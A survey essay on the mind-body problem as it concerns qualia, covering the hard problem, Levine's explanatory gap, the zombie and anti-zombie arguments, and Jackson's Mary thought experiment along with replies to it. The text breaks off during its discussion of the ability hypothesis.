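# How matter relates to qualia: the main answers and why they are hard to test

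## The question and the main answers

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the throb of a stubbed toe, the taste of coffee or the look of a ripe tomato. Philosophers have not settled how qualia relate to the physical processes that accompany them, especially those in the brain. Some hold that qualia are physical. Others hold that they are something in addition to the physical, or that they are the hidden inner nature of matter. A minority hold that experience only seems to have qualia.

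When someone stubs a toe on a table leg, the blow excites nociceptive neurons, the nerve cells that respond to damage or the threat of it. According to UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*, some of these neurons are in the dorsal root ganglia, clusters of nerve cells beside the spinal cord. Signals travel up to the brain, the foot jerks back, and the person yelps, limps and avoids the table leg for a while. Neuroscientists can study every one of these steps by ordinary methods. But stubbing a toe also hurts in a particular way, and the description of these steps does not include that feeling.

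Pain specialists distinguish the nerve signal from the feeling of pain. IASP, the international association of pain researchers, defines pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that goes with tissue damage or resembles one that does. In its notes to the definition, IASP adds that pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons. Pain could still follow from the state of the whole nervous system. The philosophical question is whether a complete account of every neuron involved would explain why the event hurts, rather than feeling like an itch or like nothing at all.

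### What the word "qualia" covers

The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, uses "qualia" for the properties that characterise conscious states according to what it is like to have them. In this sense, a being is conscious when there is something it is like to be that being. The definition does not imply that qualia are non-physical, and Chalmers adds that it leaves open whether they are intrinsic. Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, uses examples to define a similarly modest notion. Sensations, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams have the feature he is defining, while the release of growth hormone and a standing intention that nobody is thinking about lack it.

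Other authors include more in the definition of qualia. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, Michael Tye separates four uses of the word. The broadest is the neutral one. C. I. Lewis, who brought the term into wider use in 1929, used it for properties of sense data, the private inner pictures that some philosophers of the time believed people see in place of objects. Many later writers rejected sense data but still held that qualia are intrinsic and do not consist in representing anything. The most demanding use adds that qualia are non-physical, impossible to describe, and known to their owner without possibility of error.

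Daniel Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, attacked a conception close to the most demanding one. He described the traditional view that qualia are ineffable (no description conveys them), intrinsic, private and directly apprehensible in consciousness. Kind (2026), in *Qualia*, explains "intrinsic" by comparing mass with weight. An object's mass depends only on the object itself, while its weight also depends on the gravity around it. Kind also retells one of Dennett's cases, in which a drinker comes to like beer. The taste may have changed, or only the drinker's reaction to it. If the drinker cannot tell which, people do not know their qualia as directly as the tradition supposes. If liking the beer has altered the taste, the taste depends on the drinker's attitudes and is not intrinsic.

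That argument seriously weakens the strong conception of qualia, but it does much less against the neutral one, on which qualia need not be directly known or intrinsic. Dennett thinks retreating to a "modest" notion is an evasion, because attempts to explain what "phenomenal" means tend to bring back the idea of private, ineffable properties. Yet he grants that conscious experience is real and has properties, and denies only that any of them are special in the ways the tradition claimed. So when a philosopher denies that qualia exist, the claim depends on which conception they mean. As Tye points out, someone can reject all three of the stronger conceptions and still accept qualia in the broad sense.

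### The easy problems and the hard problem

The standard statement of the difficulty comes from *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1995). The word "consciousness" is ambiguous, and much of what it covers is open to normal scientific explanation. Chalmers listed seven such topics: how a system sorts and reacts to stimuli, integrates information, reports its mental states, accesses its own internal states, focuses attention, and deliberately controls its behaviour, and how being awake differs from being asleep. He called these the easy problems, meaning relatively easy, since he expected the details to take a century or two.

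These problems are easy because each concerns a function, by which Chalmers means any causal role in producing behaviour. Scientists explain a function by finding the mechanism that performs it. For example, biologists explained the gene by showing how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Anyone who then asked why it was a gene would have misunderstood the word. Similarly, finding the mechanism that turns information about internal states into speech explains how people report their pains.

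The hard problem is to explain why any of this comes with experience. Someone who knows how the brain detects the injured toe, withdraws the foot and produces the yelp can still ask why this processing feels like something. According to Chalmers, a person who asks this hasn't misunderstood a word, unlike someone who asks the question about the gene. He allows that experience may have a function, but denies that explaining the function would automatically explain the experience.

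Critics doubt that consciousness is so exceptional. Dennett imagines a vitalist, a believer in a special life force, who insists that a "hard problem of life" would remain after biologists had explained growth, metabolism and reproduction. That vitalist would be wrong, so perhaps Chalmers is too. Chalmers replies in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* that the real vitalists asked how a merely physical system could perform such complex functions, a question biologists answered by finding the mechanisms. For example, the philosopher C. D. Broad, writing in 1925, was a vitalist who took "being alive" to mean behaving in certain ways, but he did not think the same of consciousness.

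This reply rebuts the historical parallel but doesn't show that something beyond the functions needs explaining. To show that, Chalmers relies on what he calls a sort of observation, which each person makes in their own case, and he concedes that the dispute usually comes down to that intuition. The philosopher Baetu examines three criteria for dividing hard problems from easy ones (whether a phenomenon has a functional definition, whether it merely accompanies a mechanism, and whether the data are first-person) and argues that none cleanly separates consciousness from phenomena that mechanisms do explain. If he is right, these criteria don't make consciousness a unique kind of problem, though why the toe hurts could still be an unanswered question.

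### The explanatory argument

Chalmers turns the contrast between functions and experience into an argument against physicalism, the view that everything, qualia included, is physical or fixed with necessity by the physical. In slightly reworded form it runs:

1. A physical account explains structure and function, and nothing else.
2. An explanation of structure and function is not yet an explanation of experience.
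3. Therefore no physical account explains experience.
4. Whatever has no physical explanation is not itself physical.
5. Therefore experience is not physical.

The opening premise is meant to hold for any future physics as well as for current physics. Physicists describe the world as particles, fields and waves spread over space and time. They characterise properties such as mass and charge by an abstract range of possible values and by how those values affect what happens next. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and new rules for how they change, but they still describe only structure and change. Chalmers argues that one can deduce only further facts about structure and change from such descriptions. Even long and surprising deductions, such as those of chemistry from physics or biology from chemistry, yield only facts about arrangements and behaviour.

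A physicalist might try to explain feelings in terms of brain functions in two steps. Brain functions explain how the brain represents things, such as a damaged toe, and representing a damaged toe in the right way just is feeling pain. Chalmers thinks this argument uses "represent" in two different senses. In the first sense, a system represents damage when it responds to damage appropriately. Brain functions explain this, but it leaves out the feeling. In the second sense, a system represents damage when it has an experience as of damage. This includes the feeling, but brain functions no longer explain it. He expects the same change of meaning in arguments that use "perception" or "information". Physicalists who identify experience with representation would answer that he has assumed the two senses differ, which is the point in dispute.

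A person can accept the whole argument that qualia have no physical explanation without accepting the further claim that qualia are not physical. The most influential account of the explanatory gap does not include that further claim.

### Heat, pain and the explanatory gap

The term "explanatory gap" comes from Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, who began from a pair of sentences:

- Heat is the motion of molecules.
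- Pain is the firing of C-fibres.

"Heat is the motion of molecules" and "pain is the firing of C-fibres" both assert an identity. C-fibres are a type of nerve fibre that philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever physical state goes with pain. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that such an identity, if true, is true in every possible world. Yet both sentences seem as if they might have been false. Kripke could explain this impression away for heat. People who think they are imagining heat without moving molecules are imagining something else that produces sensations of warmth and makes mercury expand. The same explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that pain is not identical to a brain state.

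Levine accepted the contrast but did not draw the conclusion. He thought the sentences differ in how much they explain. Before anyone knew what heat was, the concept of heat was of something with a certain causal role: it expands mercury, makes some gases rise and produces sensations of warmth. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules could play that role, which leaves nothing about heat unexplained. The sentence about pain also explains a good deal, since the firing of C-fibres links the injury to the withdrawal of the foot. But the concept of pain includes how pain feels, and nothing about C-fibre firing makes it fit that feeling better than some other one.

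One objection is that the molecular theory of heat also leaves something out, namely what warmth feels like. Levine agrees, but takes this as support for his view, because the feel of warmth is itself a quale and so this is another case of the same gap. He also gives an example with colours. Let R be the full physical account of what happens when someone looks at a ripe apple, and G the account for a ripe cucumber. R does not explain why the apple looks the way it does, and it seems just as easy to imagine that G underlies that look. Replacing C-fibres with a functional state does not help either. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, whatever it is made of, and one can still ask why a state with that role should feel like pain.

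Levine argues that the link between matter and experience needs explaining, even though explanations stop somewhere and physicists seem content to treat the strength of gravity as a brute fact. He thinks brute facts belong among the basic physical magnitudes, whereas pain occurs only in highly organised systems, where a physicalist should expect everything to follow from more basic facts. This is a good answer to physicalists, but it doesn't work against someone willing to add new basic laws for experience. Levine also admits that he has no theory of what makes a phenomenon intelligible, so his gap is only as precise as the ordinary notion of explanation.

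He also argues that this limits what research can settle. He imagines aliens with a hydraulic nervous system. When certain "D-valves" open, they behave exactly as people in pain do. One hypothesis is that human pain is identical with C-fibre firing. Another is that it is identical with either C-fibre firing *or* the opening of D-valves. If something about C-fibres explained the feeling, researchers could look for it in the aliens. Without such an explanation, Levine argues, no evidence could distinguish the two hypotheses.

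Levine insists that none of this shows physicalism is false. Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap* reports that his later work increasingly questions whether physicalism can meet the demand for explanation, but the 1983 argument is about what people can understand.

### Two gaps

Levine's caution depends on a distinction used throughout the debate. Let P be the complete physical truth about the world, and Q some truth about qualia, such as the fact that a particular toe hurts.

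There is an epistemic gap if a perfect reasoner who knew P could not deduce Q from it. There is an ontological gap if P could have been true without Q, so that fixing every physical fact would not have fixed whether the toe hurts. "Could" here means metaphysical possibility, the widest kind, which covers what could be true even under other laws of nature. A universe with weaker gravity is metaphysically possible, though the actual laws exclude it. Kripke imagines God creating the world. If there is an ontological gap, God had more work to do to add experience after making all the physical things.

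Almost everyone agrees that an ontological gap would refute physicalism, but philosophers disagree about whether the epistemic gap is good evidence for one. Chalmers finds the same pattern in the explanatory argument, in the argument from zombies (imagined physical duplicates of people with no experience) and in the story of Mary, a colour scientist who has never seen red. Each moves from something that people apparently cannot deduce or explain to a conclusion about what exists. Water is a familiar example of how such inferences can fail. The concept of water differs from the concept of H2O, and nobody could have discovered by reflection alone that water is H2O, yet there is no ontological gap between them.

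The water case also shows why correlation, causation and identity need to be kept apart. Suppose researchers find a neural correlate of pain, a brain state that occurs exactly when people feel pain. The correlation might hold because the brain state causes the pain. In that case a law connects two separate things, and under other laws the brain state could have occurred without pain. Or it might hold because the brain state *is* the pain, as Cicero is Tully. Then there is one thing with two names, so no connecting law is needed and neither could have occurred without the other. Intervening on the brain does not easily distinguish these hypotheses, because if a drug stops the brain state, the pain stops on either of them. The common phrase that the brain "gives rise to" experience suggests causation, but Chalmers uses it only to mean that a system with the right physical make-up inevitably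 has the experience.

### The main answers

Chalmers sorts the positions into six types, lettered A to F, largely by how they treat the two gaps. He thinks all the physicalist types fail, but his classification is still useful because most of his opponents can find their own views in it.

*Physicalism.* Physicalists deny the ontological gap but disagree about the epistemic one. Type-A physicalists hold that the epistemic gap disappears on reflection, because explaining the functions explains everything. Type-B physicalists accept that the gap is permanent and attribute it to the way people think about their own experiences, much as "water" and "H2O" are different ways of thinking about one substance. Type-C physicalists expect new concepts or better science to close the gap. Chalmers considers this position unstable because any way of closing the gap seems to turn the position into one of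 the other views.

Dualists accept both gaps. They hold that qualia are something over and above the physical and that laws of nature link the two. Type-D dualists, or interactionists, hold that qualia affect matter, so some physical events are caused but have no sufficient physical cause. Type-E dualists, or epiphenomenalists, hold that the brain produces qualia but qualia have no physical effects.

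*Russellian monism and panpsychism.* Russellian monists (Chalmers's type F) hold that physics describes only the structure of matter, not what has that structure. They propose that whatever has the structure also makes up experience. On the panpsychist version, this underlying nature is itself a very simple form of experience, while on other versions it consists of ingredients that are not themselves experience. Russellian monists accept an epistemic gap between current physics and qualia. Whether they also accept an ontological gap depends on whether "physical" covers the underlying nature, a question Chalmers regards as mostly terminological.

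*Illusionism* is the view that experiences lack felt qualities of the kind that resist physical explanation, and that introspection misrepresents complex physical states as having them (Frankish 2016, *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*). If this is right, there is no ontological gap between matter and such qualities, and no truth about them that anyone fails to deduce from the physical facts. Illusionists replace the hard problem with the "illusion problem" of explaining why experience seems so vividly to have these qualities.

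How these answers are grouped depends partly on the philosopher. Frankish groups most physicalists with dualists as realists, who accept felt qualities but disagree about how to explain them, and puts illusionists in a separate group. Chalmers counts as type-A physicalism both the outright denial of consciousness and the view that consciousness exists but consists wholly in functions such as access and report. He considers the difference merely verbal, since proponents of both agree that people have these functional capacities and deny that anyone is conscious in a further sense.

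## Zombies and the argument from what can be conceived

In the seventeenth century René Descartes argued that his mind and his body were two different things, because he could clearly and distinctly conceive of himself existing without a body. He believed that God could bring about anything conceivable in this way. If God could make Descartes exist without his body, then Descartes was not the same thing as his body. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, remarks that Descartes might equally well have started from the opposite idea, that the body could have existed without the mind, which is where the modern zombie argument starts.

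### Kripke's argument from identity

Some philosophers have wanted to accept Descartes's claim that mind and body could have existed separately, but deny his conclusion that they are two things. The example of Benjamin Franklin makes this position tempting. Franklin was the inventor of bifocals, but he could have existed without inventing anything. Similarly, a mind and a body might in fact be one thing, even though they could have existed separately.

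Kripke argued that the comparison fails. "The inventor of bifocals" is a description that someone else could have satisfied. A name like "Franklin" is what he called a rigid designator, which picks out the same thing in every possible situation where it picks out anything. If two rigid designators name the same thing, there is no possible situation where what the first names exists and what the second names does not, since nothing can exist without itself. "Descartes" is rigid, and so is a name for his body. Anyone who thinks Descartes was his body must therefore deny that he could have existed without it and explain why it seems that he could.

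Some physicalists thought that a brain state is a pain because of the causal role it happens to play, such as being caused by pinpricks and causing wincing. The same state could have existed without playing that role, just as Franklin could have existed without being an inventor. On that view, the very pain someone is feeling could have existed without being a pain, or a sensation of any kind. Kripke found this "self-evidently absurd".

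Physicalists then have to show that pain only seems separable from its brain state, as heat only seems separable from molecular motion. Kripke explains the mistake about heat by pointing out that people identify heat by the sensation it produces in them, and something other than molecular motion might have produced that sensation. Someone who thinks that heat might not have been molecular motion is imagining this other cause and wrongly calling it heat.

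People can't make that mistake about pain, because they identify it by how it feels, not by an effect it happens to have on them. Anyone with exactly the same evidence as a person in pain is also in pain, so people can't have confused pain with something that only seems like it.

Kripke suspected that the failure of the usual comparisons counted heavily against the usual forms of physicalism. He did not call this a refutation, since the failure was "no proof that no moves are available".

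### The zombie argument

Kripke mostly discussed one kind of sensation and one kind of brain state. The zombie argument applies similar reasoning to the whole physical world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, Descartes never considered zombies because he thought that a body without a mind could not use language creatively or act sensibly in new situations. The idea became available once nineteenth-century scientists began to think that every physical effect has a physical cause. In 1931 the philosopher G. F. Stout objected to combining this view with the claim that experience has no physical effects, because human bodies would then build bridges, speak in Parliament and argue about materialism even if there were no experience. Campbell and Kirk used similar creatures against physicalism in the 1970s, and Chalmers revived the argument in the 1990s.

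Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, states the argument in terms of P, all the microphysical truths, and Q, a truth about experience:

1. "P and not Q" is conceivable.
2. If "P and not Q" is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If "P and not Q" is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. Therefore physicalism is false.

The step from possibility to the falsity of physicalism is the least problematic, since an ontological gap is just the possibility of P without Q. Chalmers requires Q to be a positive truth, because physicalists can accept that some other universe contains ghosts as well as atoms. If Q were a negative truth, such as that a certain stone feels nothing, a universe with the same physics plus a ghostly pain in the stone would make P true and Q false without refuting physicalism about the actual universe.

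Chalmers's argument doesn't require zombies to be possible under the actual laws of nature, and he thinks they probably are not. It doesn't even require full zombies, since it would be enough if a physical duplicate of someone could briefly see a slightly different shade at one point in the background. Objections that depend on the strangeness of a being with no experience therefore don't refute this version of the argument.

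The argument depends on what "conceivable" means. A student may be unable to rule out that a difficult theorem is false, but that does not make its falsity possible. Chalmers uses a stricter sense, in which a hypothesis is ideally conceivable if even perfect reasoning could not rule it out without observation. He also has a more demanding, positive notion, which requires that one can coherently imagine a situation where the hypothesis holds and fill in any amount of detail without contradiction. He thinks zombies are conceivable in both senses.

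The standard for conceivability has to be high, because the easier it is for something to count as conceivable, the less its conceivability shows about whether it is possible. Christopher Hill once supported the claim that pain and C-fibre stimulation are conceptually independent by noting that a person can master either concept without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, by that standard, it is also conceivable that pi is a rational number, which is impossible.

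### Water that is not H2O

The best-known problem with inferring possibility from conceivability comes from the example of water. We can, in one good sense, conceive that water is not H2O, but if Kripke is right about identity, this is impossible. A physicalist can ask why zombies could not also be conceivable but impossible.

Chalmers answers with two-dimensional semantics, a theory that gives two ways of assessing a statement at a possible world. The usual example is Twin Earth, a world where the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. The first way treats Twin Earth as our own world. If chemists were mistaken and our lakes had always held XYZ, people should conclude that water is XYZ and that "water is H2O" is false. The second way assumes that our lakes do hold H2O and treats Twin Earth as a way things might have gone. "Water" already names H2O, so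 the lakes of Twin Earth hold only something that looks like water, and "water is H2O" is still true.

| How to assess "water is H2O" | World with H2O in the lakes | World with XYZ in the lakes |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose this world is our own | True | False |
| Treat it as a way things might have gone, given that our lakes hold H2O | True | True |

Chalmers calls the pattern in the upper row the statement's primary intension and the pattern in the lower row its secondary intension. Someone who conceives that water is not H2O is imagining a world like Twin Earth. That world is possible, and the only mistake is calling it a world where water is not H2O. The water example therefore fits a more careful principle, that if a hypothesis is ideally conceivable, it would be true if some possible world were our own. Chalmers argues that Kripke's other examples fit the principle too.

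Physicalists might hope to treat zombies in the same way. Perhaps people who conceive of a zombie world have a possible world in mind but misdescribe it, because it does contain pain and lacks only something that resembles pain. This reply needs a difference between pain and what feels like pain, to match the difference between water and watery stuff. Chalmers follows Kripke in denying that there is one. On their view, if nothing in a world feels like pain, nothing there is pain. This holds whether we suppose that the world is our own or treat it as a way things might have gone, so the two rows agree for statements about experience.

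Whether a statement about physics is true of an imagined world may depend on whether we treat that world as our own. Physicists pick out mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration. Suppose that in the imagined zombie world a different property, "schmass", does that job. If that world were our own, the physical description P would be true of it. But if "mass" names the particular property that does the job here, the imagined world contains no mass, and its inhabitants are not physical duplicates of us. They share our structure, but something different underlies it. The possibility of such beings doesn't show that real duplicates could lack experience, because what underlies the structure in our world might, together with that structure, guarantee experience.

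That is the Russellian monist's position. Chalmers therefore ends with a disjunction: either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

### Whether anyone can conceive of a zombie

Dennett thinks that people who report conceiving of zombies have not done so. He writes that they "invariably underestimate the task of conception" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and end up imagining something that breaks their own definition. That definition requires a zombie to do whatever a person does and go through the same internal processing. For example, a zombie must detect the smell of brewing coffee, compare it with yesterday's, lose its train of thought and remember the distraction later. Dennett holds that consciousness just is a huge collection of informational capacities. On that view, anyone who imagined all of them at work would have imagined a conscious being.

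This is a fair warning against quick verdicts. But it shows zombies to be inconceivable only if there is nothing more to experience than the capacities, which Chalmers denies. Functionalists may have independent arguments for their view, and those would count against zombies, but they can't assume it here.

Chalmers also gives a case that doesn't require picturing a whole brain, in which tiny people take over the work of someone's neurons, each using a phone to pass on the signals that one neuron would have sent. Whether this crowd would have an experience seems at least an open question. If it is conceivable that the crowd feels nothing, it is hard to see why replacing the tiny people with neurons should make that inconceivable. Functionalists can say that the crowd would be conscious, but Chalmers only needs it to be possible to doubt this without contradiction.

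Judgments about zombies also depend on the label used. Frankish (2022) discusses work by Fischer and Sytsma, who found that people are significantly more likely to call the imagined beings conceivable when they are labelled "zombies" than when they are labelled "duplicates". Frankish argues that this weakens such judgments as evidence. Chalmers could reply that his argument concerns what ideal reasoning could rule out, not what people say. That is true, but philosophers have only their own judgments for estimating what ideal reasoning would find, and most of them encountered the idea under the name "zombie".

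Chalmers backs the impression that zombies are coherent with an argument. If the idea of a zombie hid a contradiction, he argues, the concepts of physics, which describe structure and change, would have to be linked in meaning to the concepts of experience. The only remotely plausible link he can find is a definition of experience by its function, and he rejects that for the reasons that led him to separate the hard problem from the easy ones. The argument therefore offers no new grounds to a reader whom those reasons did not persuade.

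Kirk, who helped introduce the idea of zombies, later came to think it incoherent, and his objection does not simply assume functionalism. He argues that if a zombie world is conceivable, so is the same world with experiences added that have no physical effects. The people in it would attend to their experiences, compare them and remember them. But attending and remembering are causal processes, and experiences without effects can't take part in them. It would follow that these people are in touch with their experiences and also that they can't be, which is a contradiction. Chalmers replies that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, whether or not those experiences cause anything. This avoids the contradiction only for someone who finds that kind of acquaintance intelligible.

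### Conceivable but impossible

Many physicalists grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Hill's *Imaginability, Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem* (1997) set out to answer Kripke's argument about types of sensation, and Hill developed the answer with Brian McLaughlin two years later. Doggett and Stoljar's *Does Nagel's Footnote Eleven Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* traces this answer to a footnote by Thomas Nagel, who distinguished perceptual from sympathetic imagination. A person imagines a brain state perceptually by entering a state like that of seeing one, and imagines a pain sympathetically by entering a state like the pain itself. Since the two kinds of imagination work independently, a person can seem to imagine either state without the other, so a pain and its brain state would seem separable even if they were identical.

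Hill and McLaughlin add that intuitions about zombies have different psychological sources from most other judgments about what is possible, so they can distrust these intuitions without distrusting all such judgments.

Chalmers objects in *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality* that Hill and McLaughlin explain why the link between pain and the brain seems contingent, but not how it could be necessary. People also use different processes to think about colour and about shape, which helps to explain why they can conceive of a red square, but nobody infers from this that red squares are impossible. Kripke's account of heat, by contrast, showed how a statement could be necessary and still seem contingent.

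Doggett and Stoljar note that a psychological explanation can sometimes discredit a judgment. If a drink or a device in the brain had produced the impression that zombies are possible, people would have good reason to ignore it. They doubt that Nagel's distinction between two kinds of imagination discredits the impression in this way. A person can imagine being blind without picturing darkness, and can likewise imagine a zombie by leaving out feelings, without using sympathetic imagination. Doggett and Stoljar direct this example at the claim that the two kinds of imagination cannot be combined. They read Hill and McLaughlin as making only the milder claim that combining them is unreliable. The example seems to damage that claim too, because a person who uses only one kind of imagination isn't combining the two.

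Leaving Russellian monism aside, a physicalist who finds zombies conceivable but impossible also has to accept an unusual kind of necessity. Water is necessarily H2O, but Twin Earth is a possible world that would make "water is H2O" false if it were our own. On this physicalist's view, no possible world would make "if P, then Q" false if it were our own. Chalmers calls this a strong necessity and argues that there are no clear examples outside the dispute about consciousness.

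He considers more than a dozen candidates. One is a God who exists necessarily but whose existence nobody could establish by reasoning alone. Another is the view that the actual laws of nature are the only possible ones. He rejects both, partly by appealing to the principle that whatever is ideally conceivable is possible. That is consistent, but it gives someone who doubts the principle little reason to agree. His stronger reply is that if such a God existed, the physical facts could not have held without God, yet God would not be physical. So a physicalist could not show that pain is physical just by appealing to this kind of necessity.

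Chalmers also argues for the principle directly. Philosophers introduced possible worlds, he says, to make sense of what people can rationally suppose, believe and infer, and for those purposes they need a world for every coherent hypothesis, including zombies. He sees no reason to count only some of these worlds as "really" possible. Physicalists can answer that a scenario may be useful for describing thought even if the world could not have been that way. Most try to explain why experience is an exception to the principle by appealing to phenomenal concepts, the special concepts people use for their own experiences.

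### Anti-zombies

Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, turned the form of Chalmers's argument to the opposite purpose. An anti-zombie is a physical duplicate of a person that has no non-physical properties at all and still has every one of that person's experiences. If physicalists are right, people are anti-zombies. The argument runs:

1. Anti-zombies are conceivable.
2. If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
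3. If anti-zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is physical.
4. Therefore consciousness is physical.

If anti-zombies are possible, the physical facts guarantee experience in actual people too. In an anti-zombie world, the physical facts guarantee experience with metaphysical necessity, so they must guarantee it in every world with the same physics, including the actual one. For the same reason, zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible. If both are conceivable, conceivability does not ensure possibility, and the zombie argument fails.

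Chalmers had answered a related argument by Peter Marton and Scott Sturgeon, which starts from the conceivability of physicalism itself. He grants that people may be unable to rule physicalism out at first glance, but says it is not obviously conceivable in any stronger sense. Many people find it very hard to imagine that consciousness is a physical process. He does not think physicalism is obviously inconceivable enough to use that as a premise against it, but he also denies that physicalists can use its conceivability as a premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most promising reply to Frankish is to deny that anti-zombies are conceivable.

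Frankish thinks it does not matter how hard a scenario is to imagine. It is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were one person than that they were two, yet reasoning alone rules out neither. Chalmers also cannot dismiss anti-zombies on the ground that zombies are conceivable, since a physicalist could equally dismiss zombies on the ground that anti-zombies are conceivable. Defenders of the zombie argument need an independent reason to think anti-zombies are incoherent. Frankish adds that if this reason were strong enough to refute physicalism by itself, the zombie argument would be redundant.

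Sepetyi (2019), in *Why phenomenal zombies are conceivable whereas anti-zombies are not*, tries to supply such a reason. He argues that a purely physical copy of a person consists of atoms with their arrangement and movements, and that nothing in this description is subjective. Adding experiences would make the copy no longer purely physical, so the idea of an anti-zombie contradicts itself. This argument assumes that experiences are not already among the copy's physical properties. Sepetyi defends the assumption by claiming that physical facts do not entail experience, and he accepts that denying this claim amounts to denying that zombies are conceivable. His reason is therefore not independent in the way Frankish demands.

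The two arguments may still not be equally strong. A person conceives of a zombie by leaving experience out, but conceiving of an anti-zombie requires conceiving of experience as nothing more than physical processes. It is disputed whether anyone can do this or can only suppose that it is so. Frankish says that imagining an identity is enough, and that some causal account of how people refer to their experiences could fill in the details. If "conceivable" means only that reasoning cannot rule a thing out, he seems right that the arguments reach a stand-off. On the positive notion, which requires imagining a coherent situation, Chalmers has more room to argue that the zombie argument is stronger.

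Some critics conclude that conceivability arguments in general are worthless. Campbell, Copeland and Deng, whose 2017 paper the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argue that every such argument has a mirror image that its defenders can reject only by undermining their own case. In a handout on anti-zombies, Frankish makes the slightly milder claim that conceivability has "little role to play" in deciding whether physicalism is true.

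That verdict is reasonable about the final conclusion, but thought experiments can still test which combinations of views are coherent. A physicalist who considers zombies carefully has to find a contradiction in the description, accept a necessity unlike the one that links water and H2O, or hold that physics leaves out something about the nature of matter. Which of these is right, if any, depends on whether ideal conceivability guarantees possibility, and imagining a zombie cannot settle that. Chalmers himself says that not everything depends on zombies. He thinks the story of Mary works better against physicalists who deny that zombies are conceivable, because denying this is easier than denying that Mary learns something when she first sees red.

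## Learning what a colour looks like

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the story of Mary in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and eventually knows every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or a clear sky. Then she leaves the room and sees colours. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something.

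The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia: The Knowledge Argument* sets out the reasoning in detail. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. Before her release, Mary has complete physical knowledge of human colour vision.
2. So she knows every physical fact about human colour vision.
3. On her release, she gains knowledge about human colour vision that she lacked before.
4. So there was a fact about human colour vision that she did not know.
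5. Therefore some facts about human colour vision are not physical.

In *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) uses "physical" in a wide sense that covers everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and every causal and functional fact that follows from them. Mary knows all of this, so a functionalist can't object that she has studied only neurons and missed the role that seeing red plays in people's lives.

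Similar arguments are older than Mary. In 1925 Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could perceive the structure of atoms. The archangel could work out what ammonia does to the nose and the olfactory nerves, but he couldn't predict what it smells like, or that it smells of anything, unless he had smelled it or someone had told him. In 1974 Nagel used the example of a bat, which perceives by sonar. Creatures with very different senses could all understand how the sonar works. Nagel argued that people could know all of this and still not know what it is like for the bat. He concluded that nobody yet understands how physicalism could be true, not that it is false.

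Jackson argues that what Mary learns about other people after her release is a problem for physicalism. Their experiences of tomatoes always had a feature that was obvious to them, but she had no idea of it despite knowing everything physical about them. Her own first experience of red is not a problem, because before her release there were no facts about her experiences of red for her to know, and afterwards her brain has changed, as physicalists would expect.

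Mary learns two things at once, as the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin showed with a variant of the story in which Marianna learns them one at a time. Marianna moves from a black-and-white room to one with randomly coloured chairs, tables and abstract paintings, but no pictures of the sky. She now knows what several colours look like, but not which of them other people see when they look up on a clear day. She might even guess that it is the red one, and she only finds out when she sees the sky herself.

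### Whether Mary would learn anything

Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything. In his version, someone tries to trick her by showing her a blue banana as her first coloured object. Dennett thinks she would spot the trick, because she knows exactly how blue and yellow things affect a nervous system and could notice which effects the banana was having on her.

Perhaps she could, but identifying the colour after seeing it doesn't show that she knew beforehand how it would look. Dennett tries to fill this gap with his later stories about "RoboMary" and "Swamp Mary". According to *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005), the RoboMary paper aims to show that anyone who fully understood the physical facts would necessarily be able to come to know what seeing in colour is like. *From the Knowledge Argument to Mental Substance* (2016) objects that Dennett confuses putting oneself into the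 brain state of someone who has seen colours with working out from science what that state is like. The objection seems right, since a drug might put someone who knew no science into the same state.

Dennett has a stronger case when he says that people don't really imagine complete physical knowledge. In a survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner, 82% of respondents said that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red, but none of them knew what a completed neuroscience would contain. Taken literally, the supposition that Mary knows every physical fact may not even be coherent. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the actual physical facts presumably rule out any scientist who knows them all. Restricting her knowledge to colour vision avoids the contradiction, though she would still have to know far more than anyone does.

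Daniel Stoljar makes the related point that there may be physical facts nobody has thought of from which Mary could deduce what red looks like. Tom McClelland turns this into a dilemma. If defenders of the argument can give a reason why no completed science would allow the deduction, that reason refutes physicalism without the Mary case. If they can't, we shouldn't trust our intuition about her. Defenders do have a candidate reason in Chalmers's claim that physics yields only structure and function. That makes the Mary case a vivid illustration of the explanatory argument more than an independent argument.

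### Abilities and acquaintance

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow accept that Mary gains something important, but they argue that she gains abilities rather than knowledge of a fact. On their view, she becomes able to recognise, remember and imagine experiences of red. Similarly, someone who has read every book about cycling gains an ability when they first manage to ride, without learning a non-physical fact about bicycles.

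Lewis argued for the ability view partly by elimination. If seeing red gave Mary real information, it would rule out possibilities that all her physical information had left open, and physicalism would be false. The ability view explains everything such information would explain and is compatible with physicalism, so he preferred it. This is a good reason for someone who already has strong grounds for physicalism, but it can't persuade anyone who takes Mary's case as evidence against physicalism.

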